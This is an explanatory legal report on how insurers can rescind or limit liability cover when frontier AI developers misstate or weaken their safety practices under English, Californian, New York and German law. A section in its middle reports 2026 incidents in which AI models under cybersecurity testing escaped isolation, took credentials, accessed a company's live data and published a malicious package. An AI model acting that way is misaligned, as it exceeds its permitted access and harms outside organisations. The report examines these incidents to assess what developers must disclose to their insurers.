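# Insurers' remedies when an AI developer misstates or weakens its safety practices

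## What does an insurer rely on when it covers an AI developer?

Liability insurance pays what a business owes others for harm it has caused them, and usually the cost of defending the lawsuit. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) buy it as other companies do. The chance that a model will do serious harm depends heavily on how its developer tests it and acts on the results, and the insurer learns about both mostly from the developer.

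A developer may misstate its safety practices, or describe them accurately and then relax them after cover begins. The insurer may then be able to undo the policy from its first day, which American lawyers call rescission and English lawyers call avoidance. It may also be able to pay only part of a claim, end the cover early, or offer a more expensive or narrower policy the following year. The remedies available depend on the governing law, the policy's wording, and exactly what the developer stated and when. English, New York and California law all have detailed rules on this, but the results differ.

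### From application to renewal

A business usually buys liability cover through a broker. It first submits an application, known in England as a proposal, which includes its answers to the insurer's questions, its accounts, past claims, descriptions of its controls and anything else it sends. An underwriter, the person at the insurer who decides which risks to accept, reads this material and may ask for more. The insurer then gives a quotation, which sets the premium, the limit (the most the insurer will pay), the retention (the first part of a loss, which the buyer bears) and the exclusions. If the buyer accepts, cover begins. Several insurers often divide a large limit into layers, so that, for example, one pays the first $10 million of a loss and the next pays only above that. They may all use the same application.

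Cover normally runs for a year. During that year, the insurer usually has no general right to raise the price because it now thinks the risk is worse. Before the year ends, the two sides negotiate a renewal, which is usually a new contract, and the insurer asks its questions again, so it reviews the developer fully about once a year. What it learns between renewals depends largely on what the policy or the law requires the developer to report.

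Cyber insurers once relied on long yearly questionnaires, but they now also scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from the large cloud providers (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI risks, wants AI insurers to build comparable monitoring from the outset. However, an outside scan that can find an unpatched server will not show that a developer's staff cut short a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

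### What the developer knows and the insurer does not

The public document most relevant to an insurer is the safety framework, in which a developer describes how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do when a test shows danger. A typical framework names the capabilities that worry the developer, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for each and lists the safeguards that must be in place before the developer releases a model that crosses one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. An underwriter can read these documents but, unlike the developer, does not know whether staff ran the tests properly, how close a model came to a threshold, or whether managers overrode an objection.

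A developer knows more about its safety practices than its insurer does, a problem economists call information asymmetry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats it as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It leads to adverse selection, in which the companies with the riskiest practices are the most eager to buy insurance, and moral hazard, in which a company takes less care once someone else will pay for the damage. A developer with weak testing thus has good reason to want insurance and little reason to describe its testing candidly. Once insured, a developer feels somewhat less pressure to hold back a profitable release.

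Evidence on how much insurers find out is limited. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, who reported that underwriters collect little data on their customers' use of AI. The responses concerned business customers of all kinds, so they may understate what a specialist insurer asks of a frontier developer. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models for themselves, because developers restrict access to the strongest ones and public benchmarks no longer distinguish between leading models. An insurer that cannot evaluate a model itself relies more on what the developer tells it.

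Regulation gives insurers a little information beyond the insurance application. Trout notes that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government and protects whistleblowers. An insurer with access to these reports can at least compare them with the application.

### Kinds of policy

No single policy covers everything a developer might be sued for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how three established kinds of policy might apply to AI developers, and the first three rows of the table use its examples.

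| Policy | What it mainly covers | How it might apply to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury and damage to physical property | An AI agent built into a physical product injures someone |
| Technology errors-and-omissions (E&O) | Others' financial losses from faulty technology or services | An agent gives wrong information, writes faulty code or makes a transaction in breach of contract |
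| Cyber | Data breaches and intrusions | In unusual cases, an agent opens a security hole or worsens a breach |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against the people who run the company, often with cover for the company too | Shareholders sue over what executives told them about safety |
| AI-specific | Named AI failures, such as false output or poor performance | Varies widely between products |

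Few older policies mention AI, so an insurer can argue that they were never meant to cover it, although Trout points out that courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. In 2025, brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI losses of the kinds seen so far, but insurers have since been adding AI exclusions. Catastrophes are less likely to be covered, because standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Dedicated AI policies were becoming more common by October 2026, but Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, found that much of the exposure was still spread across cyber, E&O, D&O and older casualty lines. A single model failure may therefore lead to claims on several policies, each with its own application and statements about safety.

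General liability cover is usually written on an occurrence basis, which means the policy in force when the injury happened pays, even if the lawsuit comes years later. E&O, cyber and D&O policies are usually claims-made. A claims-made policy covers claims made during its term, even if the conduct came earlier, though many set a date before which conduct is not covered. An insurer that writes claims-made cover for a developer therefore takes on risk from models already in use, so it needs to know how the developer tested last year's models as well as how it will test the next one.

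A policy may limit the insurer's total payout for the year, set a lower limit for each claim, and treat every lawsuit arising from a single error as one claim. In Trout's illustration, a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. The insurer pays at most $5 million because all 50 lawsuits stem from the same breach.

### The cover that frontier developers hold

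Most of what is publicly known about AI developers' insurance comes from press reports and, since October 2026, from a securities filing. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Financial Times story of October 2025, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold conventional business insurance. Insurance Journal (2025), covering the same story, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One person familiar with the matter said the figure was much lower, so $300 million is best treated as an upper limit. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the losses that pending lawsuits might bring. None of these reports describes what OpenAI told its insurers about safety.

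Anthropic's position is somewhat better documented, but accounts differ on who paid for its $1.5 billion settlement of copyright claims. CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's own balance sheet, while EconoFact, an economics publication, says the company's exact share is unclear. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports only that insurance did not pay for all of it, and adds that the company's directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs are rising.

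Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. In the filing, it warns investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to emphasize risks in such filings, but the warning is consistent with what brokers had been saying for a year.

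Both companies have reportedly looked at captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds to cover its own risks. Large technology firms have used them for years. A captive has little cause to accuse its owner of misleading it. But captives often pass part of the risk on to outside reinsurers, as CSIS explains. A reinsurer, like any other insurer, has to decide how far to believe the developer.

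### What AI insurers offer, ask and publish

The specialist market is small beside these exposures. CSIS gives maximum limits of $25 million per policyholder for Armilla, which sells cover for AI errors with backing from the Lloyd's market, and $50 million for AIUC. Testudo launched a claims-made product in January 2026 for businesses that deploy generative AI, not the companies that build the models. Established insurers are also adding AI cover to their ordinary products. In October 2024, AXA XL added cover to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. The addition covers data poisoning (the corruption of training data), infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC, a London specialist, added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy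 in September 2026, following its rival Beazley.

Insurers differ in how they check the risk. Beazley's underwriters ask a structured set of questions about AI governance before they grant cover. Munich Re goes further with its aiSure product, agreeing a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and paying if the system misses that target. For one mortgage-screening tool, the insurer also carried out its own evaluation. This method suits a narrow tool whose performance can be measured, but it is much harder to apply to a promise about how a company will behave when a general-purpose model turns out to be dangerous.

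Product announcements are weak evidence of what a policy would pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older lines of cover and exclusions. It counted a threat as covered if the insurer's public description named it. The paper describes the result as an upper bound because contract wording can differ from marketing, and signed contracts are generally not public. Exclusions are easier to study, since American insurers file many of them with state regulators and some of the text is public. Outsiders can therefore often read what insurers refuse to cover, but they can seldom read the terms on which insurers cover a developer, including any term about false statements.

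### A fictional example

A fictional case makes the remedies easier to compare. A developer pays $4 million for a one-year liability policy with a $50 million limit. Its application states that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and that it will delay a release if a model crosses a threshold in its safety framework. In month five it drops the promise to delay. In month eight one of its models causes other people to lose $80 million, and they immediately claim against the developer. The policy covers this kind of loss, has no retention, and makes the full $50 million available for a single claim.

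If the policy stands, the insurer pays $50 million and the developer pays the remaining $30 million, but if the insurer can undo the policy, the developer faces the full $80 million. The premium is 8% of the limit, so premiums would cover a payout of the full limit about once every twelve and a half years, before the insurer's expenses. Trout, in a rough estimate for American property and casualty insurance as a whole, assumes that premiums average 2% to 3% of limits. The insurer here has charged for a serious risk, and it relied partly on the two statements in the application to set the price.

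The outcome often depends on facts that remain unknown. One is whether the developer's executives were already planning to drop the promise when they applied. Another is whether the model that caused the loss had passed a threshold. A third is whether the insurer would have refused the business, charged more, or changed nothing if it had known that the promise would last five months.

### Representations, warranties and conditions

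The two statements in the application are representations, which are statements the buyer makes to the insurer before the contract to help persuade it to agree. A representation does not by itself become a term of the policy. If it was false, the insurer's complaint is that it entered the contract relying on false information.

A warranty is a promise in the policy that a fact is true, or that the policyholder will do or not do something while cover lasts. If the policyholder breaks that promise, the insurer can object to the breach without showing that anyone misled it at the start. Policies also contain conditions, which impose duties such as reporting claims promptly or letting the insurer inspect records. A policyholder that breaches a condition may lose cover for a claim or may only be liable to compensate the insurer, depending on the wording and the law.

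The same safety commitment could take any of these forms, with different results when the developer drops it in month five. If the promise to delay was a representation, it may have been honest when the developer made it, and the later change does not alter that. If the policy instead contained a warranty that the developer would release no model above the threshold without first adding safeguards, dropping the promise would not break the warranty, but releasing such a model without those safeguards would. If a condition required notice of any change to the safety framework within 30 days, a developer that said nothing would be in breach by month six, well before the loss.

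English application forms long included a declaration that the answers were the "basis of the contract", which made every answer a warranty and let an insurer avoid liability over a trivial mistake. The Insurance Act 2015 abolished that device for business insurance, though an insurer can still write a specific warranty into the policy. Some American policies attach the application and make it part of the contract, so a court may first have to decide whether an answer is a warranty or a representation. In the fictional case, the policy contains no warranty about testing or delay and no duty to report changes to the framework, so the insurer must rely on the application and the general law.

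## What must the developer disclose before the policy begins?

Under English law, a developer buying insurance must answer the insurer's questions truthfully and also disclose the facts that matter to the risk, even if the insurer does not ask about them. The Insurance Act 2015 calls this the duty of fair presentation. It applies to all business insurance and arises again at each renewal (*Insurance Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*, 2015). If the developer and insurer amend a policy partway through, the developer need only disclose changes in the risk that are relevant to the amendment.

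English courts have decided few cases on the duty since it took effect in August 2016. Fearnhead (2025), in *The Insurance Act 2015*, notes that many commercial disputes now go to confidential arbitration, so some rulings never become public. No court has applied the duty to an AI developer's safety practices. A developer therefore has to work out what to disclose from the statute and from cases about ships, buildings and scrap metal.

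### What a fair presentation contains

Section 3 requires the developer to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer, meaning a hypothetical competent underwriter, in deciding whether to take the risk and on what terms. A developer that does not disclose every material circumstance still complies if it has told the insurer enough to show a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions.

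A developer might tell an insurer that its tests of a new model's biological-weapons risk gave conflicting results, and that its safety team is still reviewing them. This would not disclose the results themselves, but a competent underwriter would know what to ask for. A general statement that frontier models carry serious risks would not be enough, because every frontier developer could say the same.

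The High Court dealt with a similar argument in Cometsambre v Lloyd's Insurance Company in July 2026. Cometsambre, a Belgian scrap metal dealer, had insured its liability for cargoes on ships it chartered. After about 12 years without a fire, it had five between May 2020 and October 2021, three aboard ships and two on the quayside. It renewed its policy in 2022 without mentioning the fires. Another cargo caught fire that June, the shipowner claimed against Cometsambre, and the insurer avoided the policy. Cometsambre argued that the insurer knew scrap could burn and had never sent a renewal questionnaire. The court saw this as an improper attempt to shift the burden of presenting the risk onto the insurer, according to *Insurance Act 2015*, a briefing by HFW, the law firm that acted for the insurer. The insurer's general knowledge of scrap gave it no reason to ask about a sudden run of fires.

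The disclosure must also be reasonably clear and accessible. Under the Explanatory Notes, a "data dump" of undigested information fails this requirement, and so does a presentation too brief or cryptic for the underwriter to understand. A developer that handed over thousands of raw test transcripts would risk a breach even if they included the one damaging result. It would be safer to provide a short account of the tests, the results that caused concern and what management decided, and to make the transcripts available on request.

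A fair presentation can span several documents. It covers everything the developer provides before the contract begins, including its replies to follow-up questions. Until then, the developer may correct or withdraw a statement. Its material statements of fact must be substantially correct, and it must make its statements of expectation or belief in good faith.

### Whose knowledge counts

Under section 4, a company knows only what is known to its senior management or the people responsible for its insurance, such as a risk manager, an employee who gathers data for the application, or the broker. Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how to manage or organise the company's activities.

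Under section 6, a person also counts as knowing anything they suspected but deliberately avoided confirming. If a chief executive suspects that a test went badly and tells staff to hold back the results until the insurer has signed, the company counts as knowing those results.

The Court of Appeal's *Delos Shipholding SA & Ors v Allianz Global Corporate and Speciality SE* (2025) is the main authority on who belongs to senior management. Delos owned one ship, and its sole director was a Greek maritime lawyer. In March 2018 he faced charges of belonging to an organised crime group and involvement in drug trafficking. He denied them, and the authorities later discontinued the case. Delos did not mention the charges when it renewed its war risks insurance that June. In February 2019 the Indonesian navy detained the ship for anchoring in territorial waters without permission, and after six months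 it counted as a total loss under the policy. The insurers refused to pay, arguing among other things that Delos should have disclosed the charges.

The director was the only person connected with the policyholders who knew of the charges, so the insurers had to show either that his knowledge counted as the company's or that a reasonable search would have uncovered the charges. Although he had very wide powers on paper, he was a nominee who made no decisions of his own, and his contract obliged him to follow the instructions of the Moundreas family, which controlled the company.

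The Court of Appeal held that the director was not part of senior management. A court has to identify the company's activities, find out who decides how to run them, and assess how significant each person's role is. A director will usually count as senior management, but not automatically, and someone with no formal post can count too. Delos's senior managers included the father and son who gave the director his instructions, and neither knew of the charges.

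Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026) raises the concern that a company could use a nominee director to keep awkward facts from its insurer. This risk seems smaller at an AI developer than at a one-ship company because the people who decide whether to release a model normally see its test results. The rule on deliberate ignorance applies to those who arrange not to see them.

Under the Delos approach, whether someone at a developer counts as senior management depends more on what they do than on their title. A head of safety who can block or delay a release would probably count, because they play a significant part in deciding how the company conducts its main activity. One who only writes reports for the executives might not, since the court held that involvement in an activity is not enough on its own. The insurer could point out that the government amended the Explanatory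 Notes to clarify that senior management can extend beyond the board, after the Lloyd's Market Association complained that the definition looked too narrow. However, the Court of Appeal found that this history added little to the words of the Act.

An outside director, who sits on the board but has no management job, would normally count as well, because a board makes major decisions about the business. The exception in Delos would apply only if the director made no decisions in practice.

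Outside directors often hold posts at other companies. If a director learns at one of them that a safeguard it supplies to the developer is defective, the developer is apparently treated as knowing it too, even if the director has a duty to keep it secret. The Act disregards confidential information that a broker or other agent learned from an unconnected client, but this exception covers only people whose knowledge counts because they arrange the insurance, not senior management.

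### What a reasonable search should reveal

Evaluation staff who test for dangerous capabilities will rarely be senior managers, but their knowledge still matters because a company "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it should reasonably reveal. That search may involve asking staff and may extend to information held by outsiders, such as a contractor that runs tests for the developer.

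In Cometsambre, the company denied that anyone relevant had known of one of the quayside fires. According to CMS's *Commercial Court upholds avoidance of insurance policy*, the court answered that even if no one relevant had known of it, a reasonable search would have revealed it, because the fire brigade had attended. An evaluation team's written conclusion that a model crossed a threshold should be at least as easy to find. But according to the Explanatory Notes, a search may not be expected to produce an employee's admission of his or her own negligence. If an evaluator secretly skipped half of a test and left no record, the company might not know about it or be treated as though it should have known.

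The standard is objective. *The duty of fair presentation in action* (Cowie, 2024) reports that the judge at the first trial in Delos asked what a reasonable, prudent policyholder in that class of business would do. She found that asking the nominee director about the risk would have been pointless, because he had no part in operating or insuring the ship. The Court of Appeal agreed, and thought it relevant that there was no evidence of other Greek shipping groups asking their nominees such questions. Other developers' practices will therefore affect what a court expects of a particular developer.

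That practice can change quickly, as events in 2026 showed. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of its testing partner, Irregular, left a connection open.

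In one incident, a model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

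In a hypothetical case, a developer with the same history renewed its insurance on July 1, 2026, before anyone had looked at the test transcripts. Its senior managers did not know of the incidents. Whether they ought to have known depends on whether a reasonable search before renewal would have included those transcripts.

The insurer can fairly argue that a reasonable search would have found the incidents. The developer or its contractor held the records, and Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to look. Anthropic also acknowledged that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The developer can reply that it had no reason to suspect a problem, and that a prudent developer at that time did not search old transcripts for break-ins before buying insurance. On July 1 the developer probably has the stronger argument, if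 it can show that its competitors were no more careful. By the autumn that argument was weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic had published their findings and Anthropic had urged other labs to do similar reviews.

A developer that renewed on August 1, having disclosed the three incidents its search had found, could still be in breach for not disclosing the fourth. The Act refers to what a search "should reasonably" have revealed, which could mean that a company is in breach if it searches properly but, through some failure, does not find what it should have. The Court of Appeal observed that such a result might seem unfair and contrary to the purpose of the Act, but expressly left the question open. The developer's best answer may be that the three incidents were enough to put a prudent insurer on notice to ask whether there were more.

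### What the insurer is taken to know

Unless the insurer asks, the developer need not disclose facts that reduce the risk, facts that the insurer knows, ought to know or is presumed to know, or facts on which the insurer has waived disclosure (for example, by asking a narrow question). These exceptions do not excuse a false statement or an unclear presentation.

Section 5 defines the insurer's knowledge in detail:

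- The insurer *knows* what is known to the individuals who take part in the decision on the risk, which usually means the underwriter.
- It *ought to know* what another employee or agent knows and should have passed on to the underwriter, and what the insurer holds in its own records where the underwriter can readily find it.
- It is *presumed to know* matters of common knowledge, and whatever an insurer offering that class of insurance to that industry would reasonably be expected to know in the ordinary course of business.

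Information a developer has published does not automatically fall into any of these categories. A specialist AI insurer would reasonably be expected to know that frontier developers have safety frameworks, and probably to have read the current framework of a developer it is about to insure, but a cyber underwriter who covers businesses of every kind may not be. The Explanatory Notes acknowledge that many underwriters specialise in a class of insurance more than in an industry, and that their insight into the industry may reasonably be limited to matters relevant to that insurance. It would also be unsafe to assume that an underwriter has compared two versions of a framework and noticed that the developer removed a promise.

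The test incidents were much more prominent. Sellers (2026) described the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to insurance readers on July 31 in *OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago*. By late August, labs and security firms were reconsidering how to test their models after incidents at at least three companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). An insurer selling cyber or technology cover to AI developers that autumn would struggle to argue that it had never heard of the incidents.

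But an insurer may know that incidents have occurred at leading labs without knowing one developer's record. In Cometsambre, the insurer knew the trade, but the court would not presume that it knew of its customer's fires. Publicity can also be uneven. In Delos, the charges against the shipowner were widely reported, but those against the lawyer charged with him were not. A developer would be wise to disclose its own incidents, even well-publicised ones, along with any details it has not published.

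Underwriting software may widen what insurers are taken to know. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* suggests that if standard tools routinely search company filings, news and social media, an insurer might be unable to claim it did not know what such a tool would have found. The firm notes that the courts have not yet specifically addressed this question. It adds that a long, disorganised submission might become more "accessible" if insurers normally use AI to read it.

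The wording of section 5 supports part of this argument. An underwriter does not actually know the contents of a tool-generated report that nobody read, because actual knowledge is limited to what individuals know. But if the tool has saved the developer's published test results in the underwriter's file, the insurer probably ought to know them, because it holds them and they are readily available. As more insurers adopt such tools, courts may also expect any insurer in the market to know more.

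An insurer that monitors its policyholders continuously, as Trout wants AI insurers to do, would collect more information that a developer could later argue it did not have to disclose at renewal because the insurer already had it. That argument would not cover facts that appear only in the developer's internal records.

### Which facts are material

Section 7 gives examples of what may be material: special or unusual facts about the risk, particular concerns that led the policyholder to seek cover, and anything that people in that class of insurance and industry would generally expect a fair presentation to include. The last is hard to apply to frontier AI because insurers and developers have had little time to form common expectations.

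Berkshire Assets v AXA, decided by the High Court in 2021, shows how low the threshold for disclosure is. Berkshire was formed to develop a large property project in Brentford, west London. In August 2019, one of its three directors faced criminal charges in Malaysia connected with his directorship of an unrelated company. According to CMS's *Insurance Act 2015*, the director who ran the project renewed the insurance in November without asking whether his co-directors had been charged with a crime. Two months later, a water leak damaged the apartments. The Malaysian proceedings ended in October 2020, but the court held that Berkshire should have disclosed the charges and that AXA was entitled to avoid the cover.

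The judge also held that the principles courts had developed before the Act still apply. Percy (2021) sets them out in *First English judgment on the ‘Duty of Fair Presentation’*. Materiality is a question of fact in each case, and the court judges it as things stood when the insurer took the risk, so it made no difference that the charges later fell away. Facts that raise doubts about the risk are material even if they turn out to have had no effect on it. A fact need not be decisive, as long as a prudent insurer would take it into account. To obtain a remedy, the insurer must prove that the fact was material and that, had it been told the truth, it would have refused the contract or agreed to it only on different terms (inducement).

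Suppose that, shortly before renewal, a model fails a dangerous-capability test by showing that it can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If the developer has released the model or plans to, the result is almost certainly material, because it bears directly on the chance and size of a liability claim. The developer need not volunteer any safeguards it has added since the test, because they reduce the risk. That exception does not cover the test result itself, and a prudent insurer would want to judge for itself whether the safeguards are adequate.

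The developer would have a better argument if it abandoned the model after the test and kept it secure. Even then, the result could indicate what its next model will be able to do. An old result may also matter. According to Hill Dickinson's *Breach of duty of fair presentation of risk leads to avoidance* (2026), the court in Cometsambre held that a policyholder must disclose a fact it wrongly left out of an earlier renewal if it is still relevant and the insurer still does not know it. Under a claims-made policy, test results for models already in use stay relevant.

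The developer may have to disclose staff objections to a release. Under the Act, a circumstance includes any communication made to the policyholder, so a memo from the evaluation team warning that managers had cut a test short could be material whether or not the warning was right. Courts have taken this approach to allegations of misconduct, which Simmons & Simmons note can be material even when unfounded. But if staff argue over every release, a list of every disagreement would be of little use to the insurer, and a long enough list could itself be a data dump.

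A sensible test for disclosure is whether the objection was serious and specific, came from someone in a position to know, and remained unresolved when the developer applied. An objection that led the developer to buy more insurance also fits one of the Act's examples, a concern that prompted the policyholder to seek cover.

Anthropic is not the only developer whose models have entered real systems during tests. Meta announced in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Incidents like these would very probably be material. In Cometsambre, none of the undisclosed fires had led to a claim, but the court held that a prudent underwriter would still want to know about them, because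 a fire is a typical example of an event that can create liability.

A model that breaks into an outsider's systems can do the same. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, connects Anthropic's findings with a question from Erin Kenneally. She had asked a year earlier whether a network security policy would cover lawsuits over unauthorized access or malicious code when the provider's own AI agents were responsible.

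A developer might argue that the tests were unrepresentative. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its released products, and it considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Cometsambre similarly argued that its quayside fires were irrelevant to a policy covering ships, but the court said the same scrap could just as easily have caught fire on board.

Released models and models under test have different safeguards, so the test incidents are an imperfect guide to the risks of released products. But the tests themselves harmed outsiders, and the developer will run more of them during the policy year. A developer that has since isolated its test systems can fairly present the incidents as less worrying, but it should still disclose them and explain the change to the insurer.

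The developer's explanation of an incident can be material too. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour by the models. In September, after further analysis, it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. An underwriter could reasonably price the risk differently under each explanation, since closing an internet connection would fix an operational failure but wouldn't make a model less reckless. A developer renewing its policy after such a reassessment should disclose it.

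The same reasoning applies to plans. If the executives in the fictional case were already planning to drop the promise to delay releases when they applied, their plan was a material circumstance that the company knew about and should have disclosed, even if the application had no question about future changes.

### California, New York and Germany

California law also requires an applicant to volunteer information, but the duty is narrower in some respects. Under section 332 of the state's Insurance Code, each party must disclose in good faith the facts it knows that are material, or that it believes to be material, and that the other party has no means of finding out. Failing to do so is concealment under section 330, and section 331 provides that concealment can be unintentional. The Code has no equivalent of the English reasonable search. Materiality depends on the probable and reasonable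 influence of the facts on the particular insurer, rather than on a hypothetical prudent one.

Under section 339, neither party has to communicate its own judgment on the matters in question, even if the other asks for it. A developer might argue that this covers an internal view that a model was unsafe to release. The argument would not cover the test results behind that view, and it is uncertain whether an employee's dissent counts as the company's own judgment.

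New York puts much more weight on the insurer's questions. Section 3105 of its Insurance Law covers false statements of past or present fact that an applicant makes to induce the insurer to contract. A false statement is material only if the insurer would have refused to make that contract had it known the truth. New York courts have generally held that an applicant need not volunteer information the insurer has not asked for, unless it stays silent to defraud the insurer. The duty to disclose is wider for marine insurance and reinsurance. The wider duty for reinsurance could affect a developer that insures itself through a captive, because the captive would owe it to its outside reinsurers. English law reaches a similar result by treating the captive as the policyholder when it buys reinsurance.

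Germany's Insurance Contract Act takes the question-based approach. Under section 19, an applicant must disclose circumstances it knows of that are relevant to the insurer's decision, but only if the insurer has asked about them in text form, which includes email. An applicant that says nothing about a matter the insurer didn't ask about does not breach this duty, though the insurer can still contest the policy for fraud. Section 210 lets the parties to policies covering large commercial risks depart from many of the Act's protections. A frontier developer would easily be big enough to qualify, so its policy might impose a broader duty than the statute.

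| | England | California | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer volunteer material facts? | Yes | Yes | Generally not, unless silence is fraudulent | Generally not, unless silence is fraudulent |
| Must it search for facts it does not know? | Yes, within reason | No express duty | No general duty, but its answers must be accurate | No express duty |
| Whose view decides what is material? | A prudent insurer's | The particular insurer's, within reason | The particular insurer's | The particular insurer's |
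| Executives know of a serious failed test, but the insurer did not ask | Disclose | Disclose | Usually no duty | Usually no duty under the statute |

An insurer using New York or German law therefore needs a much more specific application form. If the insurer asks only whether the developer tests its models before release, the developer would not have to mention that a model failed. The insurer would have to ask about failed tests, unresolved staff objections and unauthorized access to outside systems, and specify which models and what period the questions cover.

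## When does a statement about safety practices count as false?

A developer's insurance application may include statements of present fact ("We test every model before release"), intention ("We will delay release if a model passes a threshold") and opinion ("Our safeguards are adequate"). Courts apply a different test for falsity to each. English and California law differ most over promises about the future.

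| Statement | False in English law if | False in California law if |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: "We test every model before release" | It is not substantially correct | The facts do not match it |
| Intention: "We will delay release if a model passes a threshold" | The developer did not honestly intend to do so | The developer did not intend to do so or, probably, later fails to do so |
| Opinion: "Our safeguards are adequate" | The developer did not honestly believe it | Uncertain, but probably only if the developer did not believe it |

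### Statements of fact

Under section 3(3)(c) of the *Insurance Act 2015*, every material statement of fact must be substantially correct. A statement meets that standard if a prudent insurer would not consider the difference between it and the truth material. An honest statement can still fail this test, although honesty affects the insurer's remedies.

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for dangerous capabilities, but it skipped the tests on one of the 20 models it released last year. The statement is probably still substantially correct if that model was a small translation tool, but it is false if the model was the company's most capable one, even though the developer tested the other 19.

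Many disputes would be about the meaning of a statement such as "we test every model before release." A developer might run automated tests on every model but use expert testing only for the largest. It might update a released model every few weeks without testing it again, or let its own staff use a model for months before the public can. The words "before release" also don't cover harm that a model causes during testing, as happened in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

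California's Insurance Code has a similar rule. Under section 358, a representation is false when the facts do not match it, and the insurer can act only if it is false on a material point. Section 356 presumes that a representation refers to the time the contract is completed. A developer that applies in March and stops testing smaller models in April should therefore correct its answer before cover begins in May.

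In California, section 357 lets an applicant with no personal knowledge of a fact repeat information it believes, as long as it explains that the information comes from someone else. The applicant is then not responsible for the truth of that information, unless the source was its own agent with a duty to supply it.

The wording of a statement could matter to a developer that relies on an outside testing company. Anthropic and its testing partner did not know that a misconfigured test environment had an open internet connection. If a developer in that position had told its insurer "our test environment has no internet access", it would have made an honest but false statement of fact. If it had instead written "our testing contractor tells us that the environment has no internet access", it might not have been held responsible for the error in California, though the insurer could argue that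 the contractor was the developer's agent.

### Promises that the developer later drops

The English Act does not mention promises, so a statement about what a developer will do fits best within its category of "expectation or belief", which requires only good faith. English courts have also long treated a false statement of intention as a false statement of fact. In Edgington v Fitzmaurice (1885), the Court of Appeal held company directors liable for deceit because they raised money by saying they would use it to expand the business, when they meant to pay off debts. On either approach, the insurer has to show that the developer did not mean what it said when the contract was made.

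In month five of the fictional case, the developer drops its promise to delay releases. The promise was false if, when cover began, the developer's executives had already decided to drop it once the policy was in place, but not if they meant to keep it then and changed their minds after a competitor released a stronger model. The five-month gap proves little by itself, so the insurer would need dated emails, board papers or drafts of the new safety framework to show what the executives intended when cover began.

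If the executives were instead still considering a proposal to drop the promise, they could have honestly intended to keep it, in which case the statement would be true. But the proposal was probably a material circumstance that the developer should have disclosed, so the insurer would have a better case for non-disclosure than for misrepresentation.

People in a large company can also have different intentions. The chief executive may sign the application sincerely while the executive in charge of releases does not plan to delay any of them. The Act does not specify whose good faith counts. A court would probably look at the people whose knowledge counts as the company's, namely its senior management and those who arrange its insurance.

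California law is much stricter about promises. Under section 353, a representation about the future is a promise unless it is merely a statement of belief or expectation. Under section 359, if a representation is false in a material point, "whether affirmative or promissory", the insurer may rescind from the time the representation becomes false. That wording makes sense only if a representation can become false after it is made. The insurer of a developer in California may therefore have a remedy if the developer breaks a promise, even one it sincerely meant.

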